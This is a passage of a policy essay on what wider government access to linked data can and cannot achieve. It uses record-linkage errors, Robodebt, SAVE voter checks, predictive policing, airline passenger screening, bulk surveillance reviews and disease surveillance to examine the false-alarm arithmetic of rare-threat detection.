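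How conclusive that is depends on the size of the files. If a million people each appear once in both files, Ana's record has one correct match and 999,999 wrong candidates, so the odds that this pair is right are about 114 to 1. If the files cover 100 million people, the odds fall to about 1.14 to 1, barely better than even. An agency that gains access to records on more people therefore needs stronger evidence for each link, because more strangers will have similar details. The odds also depend on the spelling rule. If the software had treated "Ana" and "Anna" as a plain disagreement, the odds in the smaller files would have been about 4 to 1 against a match.

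The last step is to accept or reject the pair. In Fellegi and Sunter's method, software links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to clerks for fixed rates of wrong links and missed links. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, a process that *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls subjective. A lower threshold links more of a suspect's own records but also wrongly links more of other people's records to the suspect.

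Adding the weights usually assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the pair is a true match. Twins break this assumption because they share a last name, a birth date and often an address. The original method also classifies each pair separately, so it can link one record to several people.

Once the software accepts a pair, it may merge the two records and keep only one value where they conflict. An analyst who opens the merged file sees one Anna Lopez and no sign that the match was uncertain. Binette and Steorts warn that ignoring this uncertainty makes later analysis overconfident.

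### How small errors add up

Suppose that each source attaches a stranger's record to 0.1% of people, and that the errors in different sources are independent. The chance that a person has no errors across ten sources is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The other 1%, or about one million people in a population of 100 million, have at least one stranger's record attached to them. With 50 sources, the share is nearly 5%.

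Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, all ten sources use the same wrong identity number for a person, so the errors fall on the same 0.1% of people. Only 100,000 people are then affected, but each has ten wrong records, so the total is still a million wrong links, the same as with independent errors. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, with more errors for people who have common names or names that clerks spell in several ways. Binette and Steorts cite research which found that Georgia's exact-match law could predominantly affect non-white voters.

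Many wrong links do no harm. A stranger's car registration in someone's file rarely gets them into trouble, but a stranger's arrest might. The arrest may also be missing from the file of the person who was arrested, so one wrong link can produce both a false flag and a missed threat.

### Correct links, wrong conclusions

An agency can link every record to the right person and still get the wrong answer. Two well-documented examples are Australia's Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts, and the American SAVE program, which checks citizenship. Neither was built to predict threats, so they are evidence only of what goes wrong when governments join records, not of how well anyone can forecast an attack.

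#### Robodebt

An agency can misread data that was collected in a different context. According to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*, from 2015 to 2019 the Robodebt system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with the annual income on their tax returns. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year, which led to mistakes for people who worked irregular hours.

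Someone might earn A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lose the job and receive benefits for the other half. Their tax return correctly shows A$26,000. Averaging this over 26 two-week periods gives A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 every two weeks while on benefits, even though they truthfully reported earning nothing. The welfare office needed to know when people earned their income, but the tax return gave only the yearly total that the tax office needed.

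The Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It also quotes the finding of the commission, a public inquiry, that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission found evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Debts written off, refunds and compensation total about A$2.4 billion, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

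#### SAVE

SAVE's main problem is outdated information. When a state uploads a voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number, the Social Security Administration reports whether each one matches and provides a citizenship code. But immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the agency until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit, as Sooknanan notes in her ruling. Someone who got a Social Security card as a student and became a citizen ten years later may still be listed as a foreigner. In internal documents from 2025, DHS warned of "shortfalls in data accuracy" that could cause false results.

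SAVE has a second stage that can catch some of these errors. If the Social Security file suggests that a voter isn't a citizen and includes an immigration number, SAVE searches other federal systems, and a person may review the result. Without that number, the search stops and SAVE prompts the state to resubmit the case with more information. States rarely have the number because voters don't give it when they register. The state is then supposed to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

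An official at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, said his team tested and deployed the expanded system in two weeks, according to ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026). DHS later had to correct results it had sent to at least five states. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters, and more than half turned out to be citizens. One had registered at his naturalization ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff.

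The best statewide figures come from Texas, where officials checked more than 18 million registered voters and 2,724 were flagged as possible noncitizens. Votebeat's *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026) reports that officials had confirmed 578 of them as citizens by September 2026. Reporters had found only 87 by February. At least 21% of the flags were therefore wrong, and the true share may be higher because the status of some flagged voters is still unknown. A voter who doesn't answer a letter may be a noncitizen or may have moved. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah sent ballots for federal races only to more than 4,000 voters who hadn't answered.

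USCIS told Congress that its staff got the right answer in 98% of manual checks last year, down from 99% in 2024. It also lowered its target to 97%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the system, told The Washington Times that she was happy with 98% for a government program. The 98% is the share of manual checks that were right, not the share of flags, so it is compatible with the much worse figure from Texas.

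A small error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare, as a separate federal project shows. The Census Bureau analyzed 128 million voters and concluded with "high confidence" that 24,000 noncitizens had cast ballots, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (2026). Misclassifying one citizen in about 5,300 would have produced that count even if no noncitizen had voted. A Georgia election official asked whether the analysis allowed for people who became citizens as children through their parents and may have no certificate to prove it. USCIS lists errors involving a similar group among the most common in SAVE.

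### When records measure police work

A model that predicts crime learns from labels, the outcomes attached to past cases. Ideally, the label would be whether someone committed a crime, but agencies usually know only whether police recorded one, which depends on where officers were looking.

If the model's flags then decide where officers look next, the error can reinforce itself. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the files list 60 offenses in the first and 40 in the second because police used to patrol the first more. A system sends its only patrol to whichever district has more recorded offenses, and the patrol finds one offense a day. After 100 days, the files list 160 offenses in the first district and still 40 in the second. Each new record makes the prediction that the first district has more crime look more accurate, even though both districts have the same amount.

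In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) built a mathematical model in which police keep returning to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken this feedback loop, since calls can come from districts with no patrol, but they don't remove it. Ensign and Friedler also showed that changing the data fed into the system could stop the loop and let the system learn the true rates.

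Real crime patterns make the feedback loop less regular. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems with crime data from Baltimore and tracked how equally they treated racial groups over time. Treatment became less equal in most scenarios. In the exceptions, newly recorded crime drew police attention to different neighborhoods, and the group that got the most attention at the end was not the one that got the most at the start. The researchers did not run the simulation for longer because crime patterns would have shifted, and they could not have separated the effect of that shift from the effect of the feedback. The study is good evidence that feedback can increase bias, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a working police department.

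Wider access can spread this problem beyond the police. An agency that copies an arrest record probably doesn't also get a history of how many officers were patrolling the street that week. Adding millions of arrest records won't fix this. It reduces learning error, but the model only gets better at predicting arrests, and it will look accurate when tested against more arrest records.

Linkage errors could enter the same loop. SAVE's flags go to DHS investigators as well as to the states, and The Washington Times reports more than 20,000 referrals to DHS. Some presumably concern citizens with outdated Social Security records. If a later model treated a referral as a sign of risk, it would be trained on SAVE's errors as though they were facts.

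### When another source clears people

Defenders of joined data can point to the same Texas list, where 506 of the 578 people whom officials confirmed as citizens appeared because SAVE did not yet have their passport information when Texas ran its check. Access to passport records would have prevented these false flags. Linked systems can also improve over time. E-Verify, which employers use to check whether new hires may work, had early problems too, but the government now says that it wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants.

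Jenks wants the government to go further by linking tax data to SAVE and pressing more states to share their records. Whether this would clear people flagged by mistake depends on what the new source records. A passport is good evidence of citizenship, but a tax return is weak evidence because noncitizens pay taxes too. In Robodebt, dated payslips would have settled many disputes that more annual tax returns could not. The source must also cover the people likely to be flagged by mistake. For example, someone who became a citizen through a parent may have neither a passport nor a citizenship certificate.

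Even a good source helps only if officials consult it before they act. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licenses, already had proof of citizenship for some of the flagged voters. The state sent its list to the counties in October 2025 without checking those files, and did not agree to check them until May 2026. It is unclear how many people an earlier check would have kept off the list. Of Travis County's 97 flagged voters, the state found proof for 11, according to Votebeat (2026), but the county told DHS that the Department of Public Safety had already verified 65.

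Clearing someone of a predicted threat is harder than proving a voter's citizenship with a passport, because no document can prove that a passenger isn't planning an attack. Another source can help when the suspicion rests on a checkable fact. For instance, if a passenger shares a name with someone on a watchlist, a birth date may be enough to show that they are different people.

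## How well can wide data access find rare threats?

A system that joins every record correctly can still flag mostly harmless people, because they far outnumber threats. Wider access can partly make up for this imbalance, but how much depends on what the extra data contain.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. A system that screens *N* people makes *rbN* true flags and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flag is right, and *N* cancels out:

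odds = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*f*

The ratio *r*/*f* is the part that better data can improve. It measures how many times more likely the system is to flag a threat than a harmless person.

Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100 million are plotting an attack, and a system has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It is 900 times as likely to flag a plotter as anyone else. This assumed accuracy is very generous. The best register model in the Dutch birth competition was about seven times as likely to flag someone who had a child as someone who didn't, though a stricter threshold would probably have raised the ratio.

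The imaginary system flags 900 plotters and 99,999 harmless people, so its precision is 0.9%. If each flag takes one investigator a week to resolve, resolving them all would keep about 2,000 investigators busy for a year. The false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half the flags to be correct at the same recall.

Adding a second source can help. Suppose the system now keeps a flag only if the second source also looks suspicious, and that this keeps 90% of the true flags. The result depends on how many false flags it keeps:

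| Sources | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source only | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| One more, keeps 10% of false flags | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| One more, keeps 60% of false flags | 810 | 59,999 | 1.3% |
| Three more, each keeps 10% | 656 | 100 | 87% |
| Twelve more, each keeps 60% | 254 | 218 | 54% |

Some sources largely repeat the first one, such as government records that list the same address. If each of these sources keeps 60% of the false flags, it takes twelve of them to raise precision above half. By then the system misses three-quarters of the plotters, because each source loses a few more. Three sources that each add new information do much better than these twelve.

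Even the row with three good sources is optimistic, because it assumes that each new source clears people as well as the one before. The harmless people left after two or three rounds are the ones who look most like plotters, so they are probably the hardest to clear.

An agency could also flag anyone who looks suspicious in either source, to catch plotters whom the first one missed. If both sources were equally good and their errors were independent, recall would rise to 99%, but the agency would falsely flag almost 200,000 people and precision would fall to 0.5%. Wider access can therefore increase recall or precision, but increasing both requires sources that better distinguish plotters from other people.

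### Too few plots to learn from

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the end of Total Information Awareness. Security technologist Bruce Schneier, one of the critics, argued in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2005) that searching data for patterns works best with a well-defined profile, a reasonable number of attacks per year and false alarms with minor consequences. Credit-card fraud meets all three conditions. Thieves misuse about 1% of America's 900 million cards each year, many of them buy the same kinds of luxury goods, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. Terrorist plots are rare and varied, and a false alarm can lead to an investigation of an innocent person.

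Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute made a similar case in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They pointed out that there were only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each with a different plan, so a model had nothing to learn from. Flagging anyone whose behavior is unusual would also be unreliable, because everyone is unusual in some way and terrorists could avoid detection by acting as normally as possible.

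Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and security policy, replied to them before the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) said a model doesn't need examples of past attacks because it can look for the steps that lead up to one, such as identity theft, money transfers, weapons purchases and surveillance of a target. Separate models could each learn to detect one step, and the system would combine their results. Experts playing terrorists could suggest further patterns, drawing on earlier attacks and training material that extremists post online.

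This answers part of the objection. There are plenty of identity thefts to learn from, so a model could get good at finding them. But almost everyone who steals an identity does it for money, and the agency needs data on past attacks to measure how much more likely an attack becomes when identity theft occurs together with, for example, a money transfer. Without that data, it has to rely on expert judgment, which may be good but is hard to test. Even if it had records of 20 past plotters and its system found 18 of them, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and that range assumes future plotters will behave like past ones.

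Taipale also thought evasion could help investigators. When British forces set up a roadblock in their campaign against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it. This works if the detour is unusual, but someone who pays cash to avoid a financial search looks like millions of other people.

### Do staged searches solve the false alarm problem?

The critics also objected to the number of false alarms. Jonas and Harper noted that a test that is 99% accurate would flag about 3 million of the 300 million Americans as potential terrorists. Schneier imagined a system that scanned a trillion events a year, such as calls and purchases, to find ten plots. With a false positive rate of 1%, the police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day.

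Schneier's number is too high because it treats every suspicious event as a separate plot, whereas a real system would first combine the evidence about each person or group. But Taipale did not dispute that false alarms could far outnumber real terrorists. In his own example, a system that is 99.9% accurate searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists and wrongly flags almost 300,000. He objected that no sensible agency would search everyone once and then treat everyone flagged as a suspect.

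Taipale said that real systems work in stages. They start with a group whose risk is higher than average. A simple first check removes most of them, and the system gathers more data only about those who remain. Once investigators confirm that someone is a threat, they follow that person's links to find accomplices the earlier stages missed. He cited research by Ted Senator, a computer scientist, in which a model of such a system had far fewer false positives and missed almost no real threats.

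Harper (2007) called choosing a high-risk starting group a form of cheating in written answers to the committee (*Written Questions for Jim Harper*), since researchers cannot assume they know which population terrorists are in and then congratulate themselves for finding them there. The starting group does greatly affect precision. If the agency in the example could narrow its 100 million people to one million who included half of the plotters, the same system would produce 450 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 31%, but the agency would now miss 550 of the 1,000 plotters.

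Someone would have to know which million people to choose, and a wider search of the data can't identify them unless it has already solved much of the problem. But investigators can sometimes narrow the search using other sources. An informant may have told them that a group is recruiting in one town or sending people to a particular training camp. Extra data is more useful to an agency with such a lead than to one without.

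Harper also called it cheating to recover missed suspects through their links to true positives, because a real system would not know which flags were true. This objection is weaker, because investigators can sometimes confirm a flag and then follow that person's contacts, which is ordinary police work. But at that point the search is subject-based, as Harper partly concedes when he suggests that link analysis "is what actually works".

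Staging reduces the number of people who face close scrutiny, but it still requires access to the first-stage data of everyone in the starting group. Each later stage also needs new information to clear harmless people, or it will only repeat what the last one found. Taipale acknowledged that more research on real systems was needed to find out whether the drawbacks could be reduced to an acceptable level.

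#### What counts as a useful flag?

Taipale made a stronger argument about how to judge a system's success. Jonas and Harper had noted that only a few percent of people respond to targeted advertising, so marketers are wrong about more than 90% of the people they choose. Taipale replied that they should compare this response rate with the rate without targeting. If 2.5% of all households would respond to an advertisement but 5% of the chosen ones do, the marketer has halved its cost per customer. This improvement over choosing at random is called lift, and a system can have high lift but low precision.

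The data company Seisint produced an extreme example after the September 11 attacks. Its owner, Hank Asher, searched for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. His list had 1,200 names, including five hijackers who had died in the attacks. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate of more than 99%, but they are referring to the share of people on the list who were not hijackers, which concerns precision. The actual false positive rate was about 0.0004%, because almost nobody in the US population was on the list.

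The search did far better than random selection, which would almost never have put even one hijacker on a list that short. But Asher designed it after the attackers' identities and methods were known, so the list is no evidence that he could have found them beforehand. Even with hindsight, it left out 14 of the 19 hijackers.

Whether lift is enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Taipale mentions an American profile of possible hijackers that a court considered in 1971. Only 6% of the passengers officials searched because of the profile were armed, and some of those may not have been planning a hijacking. Many people would accept a 6% success rate for a short search at an airport but not for an arrest or months of surveillance.

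#### What might have stopped the September 11 attacks?

Jonas and Harper proposed following known suspects. The CIA knew by March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia, had flown to Los Angeles. He and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who was on the same flight, used their real names to get California driver's licenses, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The FBI didn't begin to look for them until late August 2001, when it assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent who had never been given a counterterrorism lead.

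Their links to the other hijackers were also easy to see in retrospect. Several hijackers lived together, and some booked flights with the same credit card, address or phone number. Jonas and Harper argue that a private investigator with an ordinary public-records service could have found the two men.

This is good evidence that better sharing of information about known suspects might have helped, but weak evidence about pattern-based search, which nobody had tried. It also doesn't justify keeping every database separate, because investigators need prompt answers from airlines and banks to find everyone who used a suspect's credit card. They can get these answers by asking about that one card, without copying every customer's records.

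Taipale regarded subject-based and pattern-based searches as two ends of a spectrum, and some of his disagreement with Jonas and Harper was about words. He wanted to screen all frequent-flyer accounts for shared numbers and then look for those with a link to a known suspect. Jonas and Harper also recommended the second step. The substantive disagreement was over the first, because it requires the accounts of everyone who flies.

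The critics' strongest point was that there were too few plots to test such a system on. Taipale was right that the critics' arithmetic for a single search doesn't show how well a staged search would perform. But Harper was right that the people proposing the search should have to show that it works. In 2007, their only evidence was a model and some anecdotes. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was similarly skeptical in 2008.

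### Screening airline passengers

European passenger screening provides some of the best public figures on a working system. Passenger name records (PNR) are airline booking data, including itineraries, contact details and payment information. EU states screen them automatically to find people involved in terrorism and serious crime.

A staff document from the European Commission (2020) describes two ways to screen passengers' bookings. Database matching compares passengers with police lists of wanted people and objects. It starts from known suspects, as a subject-based search does, but it has to go through everybody's bookings. Pattern matching compares bookings with criteria that officials wrote in advance. These might include booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, choosing a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary, or packing an amount of luggage that doesn't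 suit the trip.

At least five of every six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when an official reviewed them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The figure combines database and pattern matching. The Court still considered the system suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but it said this depended on proper human review, and it set legal conditions.

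The EDPB, the board of European data-protection authorities, quotes Commission statistics showing that the screening flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that officials passed 0.11% on to the police and other authorities. These figures show only that the system flags few people, though the Commission takes them as a sign that it is well targeted. Picking one passenger in a thousand at random would affect about as few people, and neither percentage measures how many real threats got through.

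#### Newer figures from Germany

Germany publishes more detail. Its figures for 2025 come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), and those for 2024 come from the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Both are government replies to questions from members of parliament.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
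|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matching | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matching | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases confirmed by staff | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share confirmed | 42% | 41% |
| Measures after police found a wanted person | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among these | 1,525 | 1,556 |

About three in five cases were therefore wrong, compared with at least five in six across the EU in 2018 and 2019. In 2022, German staff confirmed 87,845 of 441,608 matches, or 20%, according to an earlier reply to the Deutscher Bundestag. The improvement may be partly due to a change in counting, because the 2022 figure counts individual matches, whereas the newer ones group several matches for the same passenger and flight into one case.

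Many wrong matches are the linkage errors described earlier. The German system confuses people with similar names, and the booking data often lack a date of birth, as *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021) explains. The Commission has suggested making airlines collect birth dates, which could probably clear more wrongly matched people than adding a new database would.

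Germany's wrong cases in 2025 amounted to about 0.08% of passengers, close to the 0.1% false positive rate in the worked example. But 41% of the cases were right, compared with 0.9% of the flags in the example, mainly because wanted people and objects are much more common than plotters. Staff confirmed about 57 cases per 100,000 passengers, while the example had one plotter per 100,000 people.

A confirmed match isn't necessarily a threat. German police databases include witnesses and possible victims as well as suspects. In 2025 there were also 76,204 notifications about wanted objects, which might include stolen passports, and the government has no figures on what they led to. Among the measures involving people, targeted checks were the largest group, at 5,408.

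#### Did the patterns find anyone?

Pattern matching produced under 2% of the German cases in 2025. In October of that year, Germany was using 83 patterns, 53 of them for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. The government doesn't say how many of the pattern cases its staff confirmed, so the precision of pattern matching can't be calculated. The arrest figures count only passengers who matched an existing police alert, so they reflect the success of database matching and can't be used to judge the patterns.

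The evidence for pattern matching is mostly anecdotal. The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) reports that PNR data led to arrests of people previously unknown to the police, and that national authorities said they could not have achieved their results without the data. Some of these cases may well be real successes for pattern matching, but the authorities that run the screening supplied the examples. The Commission also admits that the statistics are unsuitable for "hard quantitative analysis" and that it is often impossible to isolate the effect of PNR data.

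A well-known American anecdote has the same weakness. In 2003 border officers turned away a Jordanian man, partly because of the Automated Targeting System, which the United States uses to screen travelers. Homeland Security officials say that 18 months later his hand and arm were found handcuffed to the steering wheel of a car bomb in Baghdad. Harper points out that it is unclear whether a risk score or an ordinary records check drew attention to him. A senior official said that the border officer had doubted the man would obey the terms of his visa, so the officer may not have suspected terrorism.

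German police also run subject-based searches, looking up named suspects in stored bookings. They and other authorities made 7,120 such requests in 2025, and the passenger data unit supplied data for 4,580 of them. The requests show that investigators want the data, but the figures don't measure how often it solved a case.

### Bulk collection in the United States and Britain

After September 11, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Although this access was very broad, analysts mainly used it for subject-based searches. They started with a number they had reason to link to a terrorist group, then looked at its contacts, their contacts and sometimes one step further. If each person has 100 contacts, that third step expands the search from 10,000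 people to a million.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified information, reviewed the program in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case, the program arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

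The Board concluded that the records mostly gave investigators extra information about suspects they already knew about, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American connection. That reassurance has some value, but the program largely duplicated what the FBI could get by requesting particular suspects' records. In this respect it was much like the second source in the worked example that keeps 60% of the false flags.

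In July 2014 the Board judged a different program much more favorably. Under this program, the NSA collects the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. The Board described about 30 cases in which this surveillance had first led the government to previously unknown terrorists or plots. The program was large, but each search started with a chosen target, so these successes came from subject-based searches. They also show that such searches can find people whom nobody suspected.

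In 2016, David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined the bulk powers of the British intelligence agencies. He and a small team with access to secret documents studied about 60 cases supplied by the agencies. He found a proven operational case for intercepting communications and collecting communications records in bulk, and for holding large sets of personal data. He thought the case for hacking devices in bulk was real but not yet proven.

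Anderson's conclusion conflicts less with the American one than it might seem. The Board assessed one program of domestic phone records and asked whether it had changed the outcome of terrorism cases. Anderson considered a wider range of data and purposes, including countering espionage, organized crime and cyberattacks, and asked whether the powers were useful and whether other methods could have done the same job. He did not decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

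His review is stronger evidence than a list of successes from the agencies, because his team could question officials and read internal records. But the agencies chose the cases, so the review cannot show how often the searches failed. Much of the counterterrorism work he described began with a fragment of information, such as a phone number or an alias, which analysts used to identify someone. Cyber defense was closer to pattern-based search, since analysts can look through internet traffic for the technical traces of an attack. That method suits cyber defense much better than counterterrorism, because cyberattacks are frequent and often reuse the same tools.

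### Predicting shootings in Chicago

Chicago's police used a pattern-based search of police records to try to predict which people would be involved in gun violence. In 2013 they began a pilot with a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in a homicide, based largely on whether they had been arrested with people who were later killed.

*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot, found that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers used the list to look for suspects. Of the 405 people killed in the city over roughly the first year, three were on the list.

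Those three made up 0.7% of the list, which is almost 50 times the homicide rate in a city of 2.7 million people. With only three deaths, that ratio is very uncertain. But even if it is right, the list missed more than 99% of the people killed, so it could have prevented very few deaths however well the police had used it.

A later study did much better. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used arrest and victimization records for almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot within the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot, a rate about 130 times that of the average Chicagoan.

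Predicting who would be shot was easier than finding plotters for several reasons. About one in 1,000 Chicagoans was shot in the period, compared with one plotter per 100,000 people in the worked example, and the model had thousands of past shootings to learn from. Victims also have no reason to hide from the prediction. The model predicted who would be shot rather than who would be arrested, so its labels depended less on where the police patrolled.

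The records came only from the Chicago police, so the data were not especially broad, but they contained relevant information about a risk that is concentrated in a small group of people. The model still identified only a small fraction of the people shot in the city. About 65 of the 500 people it ranked highest were victims, out of thousands citywide.

About 435 of the 500 were not shot. Heller and colleagues therefore suggest offering social services to people on such a list, and warn of legal, ethical and practical barriers to using it for law enforcement. An unneeded offer of help wastes some money, but police attention could harm hundreds of people listed as potential victims.

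## What do scientific datasets add?

Chicago's police could rank people by risk because their records contained names, but many scientific datasets identify no one. Governments use data such as virus genomes, sewage samples and counts of battle deaths mainly to forecast events, and wider access to such data can improve forecasts with little loss of privacy. But biobanks (stores of blood and DNA samples), long-running cohort studies and DNA databases hold data about individuals, most of whom gave it for research or to learn about their families. Wider access to this data raises the same problems as access to tax or police files, and may also discourage people from taking part in research.

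### Why events are easier to forecast

Flu comes back every winter, and health agencies publish new counts every week. A model that covers ten regions therefore gets 520 outcomes a year to learn from, although neighboring regions and consecutive weeks are too alike to count as fully separate cases. Forecasters also find out when they fail to predict an epidemic, because it shows up in the counts, whereas nobody investigates the people a screening system didn't flag.

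Total case counts are usually enough for a forecast, so the model doesn't need data on who was ill. In a small village, a total can still reveal who was ill, but agencies can reduce this risk by adding random errors to the counts they publish, as in differential privacy.

A false alarm about an event also doesn't single out a named person. If a health agency tests sewage at 27 sites every week, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 14 false alarms a year. A laboratory can check each one with another sample. The imaginary system that searched for plotters had a false positive rate ten times lower, but it wrongly flagged almost 100,000 people because it screened 100 million. False alarms about events can still do harm. A government might close schools because it wrongly expects an epidemic, or send soldiers into a neighborhood because it wrongly expects an uprising.

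### Google Flu Trends

Many cases and a huge dataset don't guarantee a good forecast. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures were a week or two behind. Google compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures, kept the 45 that fitted best, and used them to estimate the current level. In early tests the estimates were very close to the official ones.

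Flu Trends then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring. Google then revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple model that used the CDC's older figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Google's. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

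The cause was partly learning error. Google had 50 million search terms but only 1,152 CDC data points to fit them to, so some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. Google had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season. People's searches also changed when the news covered flu, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that affected what people typed. Outsiders couldn't easily check any of this because Google never published the 45 terms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

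The combined model shows that the search data contained useful information. Google's mistake was to use the search data in place of the official counts rather than alongside them. An agency that buys a large private dataset could make the same mistake, and it would be harder to notice if there were no official count to check the results against.

### Looking for viruses in sewage

Sewage provides more direct evidence of infection than searches do because infected people shed the virus itself. The CDC receives data from about 1,500 wastewater sampling sites, most of which use PCR, a test that looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance. PCR is sensitive, but it can't find a virus it wasn't designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so in principle it can detect any pathogen, including a new one.

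Staff collect sewage, usually where it enters a treatment plant. A laboratory filters out some of the solids and bacteria, extracts the genetic material and runs it through a sequencing machine, which produces millions or billions of short fragments called reads. Software compares the reads with known genomes and counts how many come from each pathogen. It can also look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends following up an unexpected result with a repeat sample and a second kind of test, such as PCR.

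The main difficulty is that almost none of the reads come from viruses that infect people. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review of these methods, cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of reads could be assigned to any virus, even after the laboratory removed solids and bacterial cells. Most viruses that sequencing detects in sewage infect bacteria or plants.

#### How much sequencing does it take?

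*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman et al.) combines sequencing data from four studies with infection estimates for 11 human viruses. For each virus, it estimates the share of reads to expect at a given level of infection. This share determines how much sequencing a working system would need, and therefore its cost.

Let *a* be the share of reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. Let *c* be the percentage of the population infected so far, and *k* the number of viral reads that the software needs before it raises a flag. If the software adds up its reads from all weeks, the number of reads it needs each week is *k*/(*ac*). The table uses invented values, with *k* at 100 and a price of $1,000 per billion reads:

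| Share of reads at 1% weekly infection | Infected so far at the flag | Reads per week | Sequencing cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 billion | $52,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 billion | $520,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10 billion | $520,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 100 billion | $5.2 million |

These costs are for one site and exclude sampling and staff. In a city of a million people, a flag at 1% comes after 10,000 infections. Flagging at 1,000 infections requires ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every week, the flag then comes a little over three weeks earlier, which could be well worth the cost early in a pandemic.

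A laboratory can save money by using chemical probes that pull out the genetic material of selected viruses before sequencing. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that untargeted sequencing wasn't sensitive enough to track how viruses spread and changed, while sequencing with probes provided genetic information on several respiratory viruses at once. Tracking variants takes more of a virus's genome than detecting it does, so this result doesn't rule out untargeted sequencing for early warning. Probes also work best on known viruses, which makes them less useful for finding new ones, the main advantage of untargeted sequencing.

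The concentration of virus in sewage can also vary while the number of infected people stays the same, because people shed very different amounts. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* (Nauta, McManus and colleagues, 2023) found this variation in a simulation. A single high reading is therefore weak evidence of an outbreak.

#### What wider access would add

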